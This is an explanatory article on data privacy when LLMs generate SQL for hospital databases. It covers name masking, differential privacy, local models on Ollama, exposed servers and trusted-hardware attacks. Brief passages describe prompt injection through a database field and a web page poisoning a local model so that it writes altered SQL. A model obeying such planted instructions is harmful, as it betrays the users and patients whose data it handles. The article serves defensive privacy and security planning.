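SELECT COUNT(T1.C1)
FROM T1
JOIN T3 ON T1.C1 = T3.C10
JOIN T2 ON T3.C11 = T2.C6
WHERE T2.C7 = 'V1'
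  AND T1.C3 = 'V2';
```

Local software now puts the original names and values back. The restored query still has an error, because it searches a column of whole numbers for the word "positive". MaskSQL runs the query and gives the outcome, the question and the real schema to the small local model, which should change `'positive'` to `1`. The query also counts a patient twice if the hospital admitted her twice. The remote model could have avoided this by adding `DISTINCT`, but the problem is harder to notice when patients and admissions are called `T1` and `T3`.

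### What masking costs in accuracy

Abedini and colleagues tested MaskSQL on 300 difficult BIRD questions, with GPT-4.1 as the remote model and Qwen2.5-7B as the local one. They also tried a milder version that masked only the names of people, places and occupations.

| Method | Correct answers | What the remote model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone, with the best prompting method tested | 50.66% | Nothing |
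| MaskSQL, everything masked | 55.66% | Symbols, and any words that the masking missed |
| MaskSQL, only people, places and occupations masked | 62.66% | Most of the question and schema |
| GPT-4.1 without masking | 75.66% | The whole question and schema |

Full masking therefore lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, but still scored five points higher than keeping everything local. That lead is 15 questions out of 300, and chance could explain most of it. Both models are now old, and a better local model might make the remote one unnecessary. MaskSQL also used 6,114 tokens per question, about four and a half times as many as the unmasked prompt, although the local model processed some of them.

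Much of MaskSQL's accuracy depends on the local steps. Accuracy fell to 35.33% without the final local correction, and to 34.33% when the small model restored the names instead of using the stored list. Such systems should restore names with ordinary software, which can look up `C7` in a list without error.

Other research supports the idea that the links matter more than the names. Helwig (2026), in *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone*, replaced the names in 11 simpler public databases with meaningless ones without telling the model which words in the question they matched. Accuracy fell from 92% to 42%, a much larger loss than MaskSQL's, though the two losses are not strictly comparable because the test sets differ.

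### How much stays hidden

MaskSQL masked 61.36% of the sensitive words in the questions, on average. The other 39% went to the remote model in plain text, mostly because the local model has to recognise a word before the software can replace it. If the local model fails to link "HIV" to a column, the word stays in the question and reveals what the neighbouring symbols mean.

The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 the masked questions and schemas and told it to guess the original words. It failed to recover 75.47% of them. Combining the two figures gives a rough estimate for 100 sensitive words:

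```
sent in plain text                        39
masked, but guessed by GPT-4.1            15
masked and not guessed                    46

0.6136 × 0.7547 = 0.463
```

Fewer than half of the sensitive words stay hidden. This estimate assumes that masked words were equally easy to guess in well-masked and badly masked questions, because both percentages are averages over questions. It also assumes that every masked word was sensitive, and it counts "patients" and "HIV" as equally important. The true figure is probably below 46%, because the researchers accepted only exact matches and counted a guess of "HIV infection" for "HIV status" as a failure.

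The milder setting hides much less, about 24 of 100 words. Its masking rate was 27 points lower, and GPT-4.1 recovered a share of the masked words that was four points higher. Many of the words left exposed were ones this setting was never meant to hide.

Better linking would reduce the leakage but not eliminate it. Even when the researchers masked every sensitive word correctly, GPT-4.1 recovered about 14% of the masked words. The structure of a database reveals something about its subject. A table that contains a date and connects two other tables could well be a list of visits, orders or admissions, and the visible words of the question narrow the possibilities.

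### Stronger attacks

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and current models would probably guess more. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on masked SQL prompts with a 2026 model, but related work gives some idea of the risk.

In *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*, Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid one kind of information in a schema at a time and asked GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than GPT-4.1, to fill it in. The model recovered 35% of the hidden table names when the visible part contained clues, such as related column names, and 20% when it did not. For columns that were not keys, the figures were 61% and 19%. Averaged over all the hidden names, it recovered about a quarter of each kind. Masking only the most sensitive name therefore protects very little if related names stay readable, as when an administrator renames `hiv_status` to `C3` but leaves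 `diagnosis`, `treatment` and a table called `hiv_clinic` unchanged.

Attackers can also search the web. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) gave anonymised interview transcripts to models that could do so. Even after the researchers masked names and similar details, at least one of the models identified the speaker in 85.3% of a sample. A real attacker would still have to work out which model was right. Transcripts are also much longer than a database question, and the speakers had left traces that a web search could find. The result is more relevant to a table of doctors' notes than to the question about New York Hospital.

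Substituting names hides who a question is about, but does little to hide what kind of organisation is asking. A model can guess from the rest of the prompt that `T1` means patients, but nothing there suggests that `V1` is Maria Jensen. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial of 100 queries in which Claude recovered only 1.53% of the personal details that placeholders had replaced, and none when the software had used realistic substitutes, such as another person's name.

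Realistic substitute names can make errors in SQL queries harder to notice. If the software replaces "Maria Jensen" with "Anna Holt" and fails to change it back, the query may match a real Anna Holt at the hospital and return the wrong patient's treatment to the doctor. With a placeholder such as `V1`, the query would find nothing and somebody would notice the mistake.

### Why results are harder to mask than queries

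A summary, unlike a query, is about the values, so hiding them takes away what the model is supposed to summarise. Suppose the doctor wants a summary of the patients admitted in May, and the client replaces only their names:

```
patient  admitted    diagnosis  treatment
P1       2026-05-03  HIV        dolutegravir
P2       2026-05-09  asthma     salbutamol
```

The model can write a useful summary of these rows. But as with sample rows, the admission date and diagnosis can still identify Maria Jensen, and the rows may legally count as personal data. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives a similar example of a 37-year-old woman who works as a nephrologist in Brisbane.

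If the client replaces the dates, diagnoses and treatments as well, the model can identify that `P1` has `D1` and takes `M1`, and count how often `D1` occurs. It cannot detect related diagnoses or doses that look wrong, or calculate an average age from symbols. The software could keep the order of the dates or group ages into decades, but each of these reveals information that an attacker could use.

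Hiding column names does not help much once real values are in the prompt. A column called `C5` that contains `dolutegravir`, a drug for HIV, is easy to interpret. Helwig's system, which works out what columns mean from their contents, decoded 95.5% of 134 diagnosis codes from a clinical database without being told what they were. It did worse on ordinary columns, describing 42% of them and recovering a little under half of what the human documentation contained.

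Restoring the names is also harder in a written answer than in a SQL query. A query repeats `V1` exactly, but a written answer may refer to "both of them" or "P1's second admission". Doctors' notes can also refer to the same patient as "Mrs Jensen" in one row and "MJ" in the next. If the software treats these as two people, the summary is wrong, and if it misses one, it sends that name to the external model.

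Totals, lists and standard reports are safer to produce locally, with the rows kept out of the prompt, as in the template method described earlier. When a model has to interpret the records themselves, masking is unlikely to be enough for sensitive data.

### What a formal guarantee would add and cost

MaskSQL's privacy score measures what one model failed to guess on one set of questions. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* points out that such attack tests don't guarantee privacy for new data or against a stronger attacker. It proposes measuring how many people a redacted text could still describe, because an attacker is less certain who the text is about when more people fit it.

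*Differential privacy* goes further and limits what anyone can learn about one person, whatever else they know and however good their model is. It does this by adding random noise to the results. For every possible answer, the noise must satisfy this condition:

```
P(answer, with Maria Jensen in the data)
    ≤  e^ε × P(answer, without her)
```

The same must hold with the two sides swapped, and for every other patient. The hospital chooses the number ε (epsilon). With a small ε, the answers look almost the same whether or not Maria Jensen is in the database, so they reveal almost nothing about her.

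For a count, each patient changes the true answer by at most 1, and the usual method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε:

```
ε = 1      average error   1 patient     e^1    = 2.72
ε = 0.1    average error  10 patients    e^0.1  = 1.11
```

This would stop the trick described earlier, in which a user compared totals of 212 and 211 HIV-positive patients. With ε = 0.1, the two answers might be 205 and 219, and the user could learn very little about Maria Jensen from the difference.

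The doctor could still plan with a total that is off by ten, but the same noise would make the answer useless for a ward with three such patients. Privacy loss also adds up, because every answer reveals a little more. Twenty questions at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 2, which allows a factor of 7.4 instead of 1.11. At some point the hospital has to refuse further questions or accept weaker protection. The method cannot produce a list of patients at all, since each row describes one person.

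*SAFENLIDB* (2025) measured this loss as the average difference between noisy and true query results. Its own approach, which trains the model to protect the data, produced errors about as small as those from adding noise to the results of perfectly correct SQL, and sometimes smaller. But training gives a weaker privacy guarantee than adding noise, because it sets no mathematical limit on what can leak.

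Adding noise to the query results does not protect the prompt, so the provider would still see the table names and the doctor's question, including any name she typed. Researchers have also applied differential privacy to text by randomly replacing words with similar ones. Abedini and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy a serious obstacle for SQL, where one wrong word can select the wrong column. They list a provable privacy guarantee for MaskSQL as future work.

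*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with data it cannot decrypt, so in principle a provider could run its model on a prompt without reading it. Abedini and colleagues rule this out for now because it requires so much extra computation.

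## Running the model locally or in an environment you can verify

Masking leaves part of the prompt readable and makes results hard to summarise. An organisation can instead send the full prompt to a model on a machine it controls, or to a host that can prove which software will handle the text. Both options mostly use *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. The table compares four places to run a model.

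| Where the model runs | Who can read the prompt | What the organisation has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's computer | The user, the computer's administrators and any malware on it | The database client and the program that runs the model | A computer with enough memory, and less accurate answers |
| The organisation's own server | The server's administrators, and anyone watching an unencrypted internal network | Its own staff and settings | Graphics processors, electricity and somebody to maintain them |
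| A private endpoint at a cloud provider | The cloud provider | The provider's access controls and contract | A price per request plus a small connection fee, or rent by the hour |
| A host with trusted execution environments | Only the protected software, if the protection works | The chip makers, the protected software and the data centre's physical security | A price per request or hourly rent, plus the work of checking the host |

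None of these arrangements stops prompt injection, because a local model can also follow an instruction planted in `intake_notes`.

### Connecting a database client to a local model

Ollama is a free program that loads a model and answers API calls from other software on the same machine. DBeaver can use it in place of a remote provider. The setup takes five steps:

1. Install Ollama and download a model with `ollama pull <model>`.
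2. Set the environment variable `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` and restart Ollama, which turns off the models that run on Ollama's own servers.
3. Set `OLLAMA_CONTEXT_LENGTH` high enough for the schema, as explained below.
4. In DBeaver's AI preferences, choose Ollama and enter the address `http://localhost:11434`. Ollama needs no API key.
5. Block the computer's internet access, leave the connection to the database open, and ask a question. If the assistant answers, the model is running inside the organisation.

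DBeaver then sends the doctor's question to Ollama, which returns the SQL, and the question never leaves the computer. *Data Security and AI*, a blog post about this combination, notes that DBeaver still shares only metadata by default. That limit is less necessary with a local model, so the hospital could let DBeaver share sample rows too, for a small gain in accuracy.

The administrator should also delete any saved profiles for remote providers. Otherwise a doctor who finds the local model slow can switch a conversation to a remote provider, and DBeaver will send that provider the whole conversation.

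### How much memory a model needs

A model's *parameters* are the numbers it learned in training, and the computer has to keep all of them in memory. Developers usually publish them at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. *Quantisation* rounds them to fewer bits, which saves memory but can make the answers worse. The calculation for two of Alibaba's open-weight models from 2026 is:

```
memory for the model = parameters × bytes per parameter

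                   16-bit (2 bytes)   8-bit (1 byte)   4-bit (0.5 bytes)
Qwen3.5-9B              18 GB              9 GB              4.5 GB
Qwen3.8-27B             54 GB             27 GB             13.5 GB
```

The model also needs working memory. In an example in Ollama's documentation, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 42 GB, 20% more than the 35 GB that the parameters alone would need at 4 bits each. With the same allowance, the smaller Qwen model needs about 5.4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and the larger one needs about 16.2 GB, which fits on a graphics card with 24 GB.

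This allowance is enough only for short prompts, because working memory grows with the length of the text. For each token (word fragment), the model stores two lists of numbers in every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, an older model from Meta with 32 layers, the calculation is:

```
2 lists × 32 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

 4,096 tokens    0.5 GB
84,000 tokens   11.0 GB
```

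Ollama's documentation gives 4,096 tokens as the default *context window*, the most text the model can take into account at once. The hospital's three tables fit easily, but a large company schema does not, and a model that receives only part of the schema will guess the missing names. The second line uses the average prompt length in a test with about 1,000 columns per database. Storing the lists at 8 bits halves the memory they use, with little effect on the answers.

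A server that handles four requests at once needs four times as much working memory. On a personal computer, the database client and other programs also need memory. *Data Security and AI* describes Ollama as slow and disappointing on a machine with 16 GB of memory and recommends at least 32 GB.

### How accurate local models are

The BIRD test counts an SQL query as correct if it returns the same rows as a reference query. *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, an article in The Decoder, lists the leading hosted systems on BIRD in 2026. Gemini-SQL2, which Google had not released to the public, scored 80.04%, GPT-5.5 about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. BIRD's reported human score is 92.96%.

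*EviLink* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached 66.23% with Qwen3.8-27B writing the SQL and another open-weight model of similar size choosing the tables and columns. A hospital could run both models on its own server. The score is well above the local model's 50.66% in the MaskSQL tests, though those used a harder set of questions. The method is slow because it writes several versions of each query, runs them and picks the most common result, using about 28,500 tokens per question.

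A simpler setup scores lower. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder, a model family from 2024, a single prompt with only the table and column names. Each question took about 420 tokens, including the answer. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 42.6%, the 14-billion version 52.0% and the 32-billion version 54.9%. Letting the largest version see its error messages and try again raised its score to 56.2%. These models ran at 16 bits, so a 4-bit copy on a laptop may do worse.

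Beskorovainyi also sent the same questions to a hosted copy of the largest version, which scored 54.5%. Local models therefore lose accuracy because of their smaller size rather than where they run.

The gap is wider on harder tests. BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025) uses newer databases and includes tasks that change data. On its leaderboard of 2 March 2026, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B completed 15.75% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.43%. The Qwen model's score was two fifths of Claude's, compared with about three quarters on BIRD.

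Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 tasks modelled on company databases, often with more than 1,000 columns. On the May 2026 leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, the top system scored 90.31, and the best entry listed with a hosted model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) scored 82.63. An agent using the open-weight DeepSeek 3.2 scored 70.38. But that model has 671 billion parameters, so its weights alone take up about 336 GB of memory at 4 bits each. Zheng and colleagues scored 39.07% on 517 of the tasks with Qwen3.6-27B, even though a much larger open-weight model chose the tables and columns for it.

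| Test | Mid-sized open-weight model | Very large open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B: 66.2% | No comparable figure | GPT-5.5: 72.8% |
| LiveSQLBench, March 2026 | QwQ-32B: 22.3% | Kimi 2.5: 29.9% | Claude Opus 4.6: 39.4% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow, May–September 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B: 39.1% | DeepSeek 3.2: 70.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 82.6% |

The software around the model accounts for much of the difference in scores on Spider 2.0-Snow. The older DeepSeek-V3 scored 8.78 with a basic agent and 38.03 with a better one. With the basic agent, the open-weight Qwen3-Coder beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 31.08 to 25.78. Training a model specifically for SQL also helps. A 32-billion-parameter model that Snowflake trained this way led BIRD when it came out in 2025, ahead of every hosted model on the list.

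These scores are rough guides because the tests contain many mistakes. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, by Jin, Choi and colleagues, reports errors in 52.8% of the tasks in a small version of BIRD and 62.8% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow. Correcting part of BIRD moved some systems by up to nine places in the rankings. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) adds that many Spider 2.0 questions have several valid answers, so Spider 2.0's maintainers keep changing the scoring. The hosted models in the table also have successors, so the current gap may be larger.

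The doctor's question needs two joins and two conditions, and a mid-sized local model should usually get it right. A question that combines ten tables or depends on an unwritten rule is much riskier. The errors are also hard to notice. Beskorovainyi's largest model still got 672 questions wrong after correcting itself, and for 640 of them the query ran normally but returned the wrong result.

A hospital can learn more from its own data than from these tests. It could collect 50 real questions with answers that an analyst has checked, and run the questions through the local model. If the model gets 40 right, its true accuracy on such questions is probably between about 70% and 90%, which is precise enough for the hospital to decide whether an analyst must review every query.

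Small models can also help without writing any SQL. *AttnLink* (2026) describes a method for training Qwen3.5-9B to choose the relevant tables, and the trained model kept every necessary table for 98% of BIRD's questions. A hospital could run such a model locally to choose which tables to reveal to a remote model.

### How a local setup can still leak

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its local API has no login. If an administrator sets `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0` so that colleagues can use the model, anyone who can reach the server over the network can use it too. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), Ollama's maintainers have repeatedly declined to add a login and recommend putting a proxy in front of the program.

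Many people skip that step. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* ("Open Ollama servers often show traces of strangers") that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. On 54.8% of them, the list of models showed signs that outsiders had used the server. In September, Paganini (2026) reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP login. "AI endpoint" is a broad term, so this is not a count of open model servers, let alone of servers that handle database questions.

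Attackers find such servers quickly. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 decoy servers that received their first malicious request within five hours. Most visitors only probed the servers, and about 6% of the addresses prompted a model to generate text.

Ollama's API has no command for reading earlier prompts, but Cornelißen describes a flaw in versions before 0.17.1 that exposes the server's memory, which can include text the model is processing. Outsiders can also replace a model on an open server with an altered copy. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how a web page could plant lasting instructions in a local model through the user's browser, because Nvidia's agent software had left Ollama's API open. Such instructions could change the SQL a database assistant writes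 for every user.

Docker is a common way to install server programs, but Ollama's Docker example uses the setting `-p 11434:11434`, which opens the port to other machines. The Linux firewall tool `ufw` won't block this access because Docker bypasses it. Cornelißen recommends `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` instead. If colleagues need access, the hospital should add a proxy that requires a login and encrypts the connection. The sample proxy configuration in Ollama's documentation has no login or encryption.

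The shared server may also sit behind a gateway such as LiteLLM. Microsoft (2026) warns that a gateway can hold database connection strings as well as model keys, and describes attackers who ran their own commands on one. Such attackers could steal a hospital's database password even if its prompts never leave the building.

#### Cloud models that look local

Some models that users can select in Ollama run on Ollama's servers. Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025) explains that they "behave like regular models", so the same commands list and start them. The main sign that a model runs remotely is its name, as in `qwen3-coder:480b-cloud`. Rapid7 found at least one cloud model listed on 79% of the open servers. Ollama promises not to store prompts sent to cloud models, but it still receives them.

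There seems to be no documented case of Ollama switching from a local model to a cloud model by itself. A gateway such as LiteLLM can do so if an administrator has named a cloud model as the fallback for failed requests. If the hospital's server is then overloaded and returns an error, the gateway sends the doctor's prompt to the cloud model, and the doctor sees only a normal answer. The hospital should allow only local models as fallbacks and block the gateway's outgoing connections.

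#### Telemetry and saved chats

Telemetry is usage data that a program sends to its maker. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* states that the company may collect details such as the app version and the number of requests, but not local prompts. The database client may send more than Ollama does. *Local LLM Privacy Risk* (Ganglani, 2026) reports on the recorded network traffic of an Ollama setup and lists the client's telemetry as one of three real leaks, along with open APIs and the `0.0.0.0` setting.

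Local programs also save conversations, usually as unencrypted files. Ollama's command-line program saves the user's questions in `~/.ollama/history` unless the user sets `OLLAMA_NOHISTORY=1`. DBeaver's debug log can contain whole prompts. If a backup program copies the doctor's home folder to a cloud service, it copies these files too, and anyone who steals the laptop can read them unless its disk is encrypted. The hospital should run a test with marked data, search for the files that contain it, exclude them from backups and delete them regularly.

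### Private endpoints at a cloud provider

A private endpoint is a network connection that reaches a cloud company's services without crossing the public internet. With AWS PrivateLink, for example, the hospital's cloud network can send prompts to Amazon Bedrock through an internal address. This keeps outsiders from observing the traffic, and the hospital can block every other route to a model.

The connection is private, but it leads to the usual model service, so AWS's computers still decrypt the prompt and the chosen model's storage rules still apply. If a tool is said to use a "private" model, a buyer should ask whether that describes the network, the machine or the contract. AWS has charged about one cent an hour for each private connection in its US regions, or roughly $7 a month, plus a small fee for the data.

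The hospital can also rent a server with a graphics processor and run an open-weight model on it. No model provider then receives the prompt, and the hospital decides what to log. The cloud company still owns the hardware and could in principle read the server's memory, although its contract and internal controls should prevent this.

Renting rarely saves money. Suppose the server costs $3 an hour and runs all month:

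```
$3 × 24 hours × 30 days            = $2,160 a month
$2,160 ÷ $0.099 per hosted question ≈ 21,800 questions
```

The second line uses the average cost of a task with Claude Opus 4.6 on LiveSQLBench. The hospital would have to ask almost 22,000 such questions a month before the rented server became cheaper, and the server's answers would be less accurate. The number would be far higher with a cheaper hosted model, so the reason to rent or buy a server is control over the data.

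### How trusted execution environments work

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. The processor encrypts the data it keeps in memory, so an administrator who copies the memory cannot read it. Intel and AMD build this into server processors, and Nvidia has offered a matching mode for its graphics processors since the H100.

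Encryption alone doesn't help if the protected software saves every prompt to a file. The customer therefore needs to know what software is running, and *remote attestation* provides the evidence. Details differ between providers, but the check works roughly like this:

1. When the protected environment starts, the processor computes a *hash* of the software it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
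2. The customer's program sends a random number, so that the host cannot reply with an old report.
3. The processor creates a report with the hash, the random number and a public encryption key that belongs to the protected environment. It signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The graphics processor produces a report of its own.
4. The customer's program checks the signatures against the makers' certificates, and checks that the chips have current security updates and are not in a debugging mode.
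5. It compares the hash with the one published for a version of the software that somebody has inspected.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the prompt with the key from the report. Only the protected environment can decrypt it.

Customers tend to leave out steps 4 and 5. An ordinary database client uses a normal encrypted connection and does not request a report, so the hospital has to trust the host's claim that the protection is on. To verify that claim, the hospital needs a small program on its own machine that performs the checks and forwards the client's requests. Some hosts supply this program.

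A router between the client and the host removes much of the protection because it decrypts the prompt before passing it on. Phala, one of the compromised hosts described earlier, specialises in hosting models in verifiable environments. But the affected requests came through OpenRouter, so customers could not encrypt their prompts directly to an environment they had checked.

By the end of 2025, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud were renting out machines with protected Nvidia processors, on which customers could install their own models. Phala and Tinfoil were selling access to models already running in similarly protected environments. Apple and Google also use such environments for their phone assistants, but a database client cannot connect to those services.

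Phala and its partners tested language models on H100 processors in 2024 and measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most queries, and almost none for large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the main processor and the graphics processor. Phala sells the technology, but this explanation is plausible because the calculations themselves run at normal speed.

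### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 that fits between a server's memory and its main board and records the encrypted data passing through. The processors encrypt a given value at a given memory address the same way every time, so the researchers could look for repeated patterns. From these they recovered the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. On AMD processors, they recovered keys belonging to software inside the protected environment, but not AMD's own signing key.

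With one of the Intel signing keys, a dishonest host can sign a report for a protected environment that doesn't exist. The customer's program would accept the report and send the prompt to an ordinary machine. The researchers showed they could misuse Nvidia's attestation the same way. Shortly before, another team had published Battering RAM, which attacks an older type of memory with a device that cost about $50.

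Both attacks require physical access to a server, and Intel and AMD do not claim that their technology stops physical attacks. The protection is therefore useful against a remote intruder or an employee who has an administrator's password but no access to the building, but it is much weaker against the owner of the hardware. A valid report from an unknown seller on a home internet connection proves very little. A protected server in a large, guarded data centre is a reasonable place for patient records if the contract is also in order.

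### Computing on encrypted prompts

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the host with the prompt, but it is still far too slow. THOR, a system presented at a 2025 security conference, needed about ten minutes on one graphics processor to handle 128 tokens with BERT-base. Qwen3.5-9B is roughly 80 times as large as BERT-base, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters. A model that writes SQL also has to repeat its calculations for every token of the query, whereas BERT-base reads a text once to classify it.
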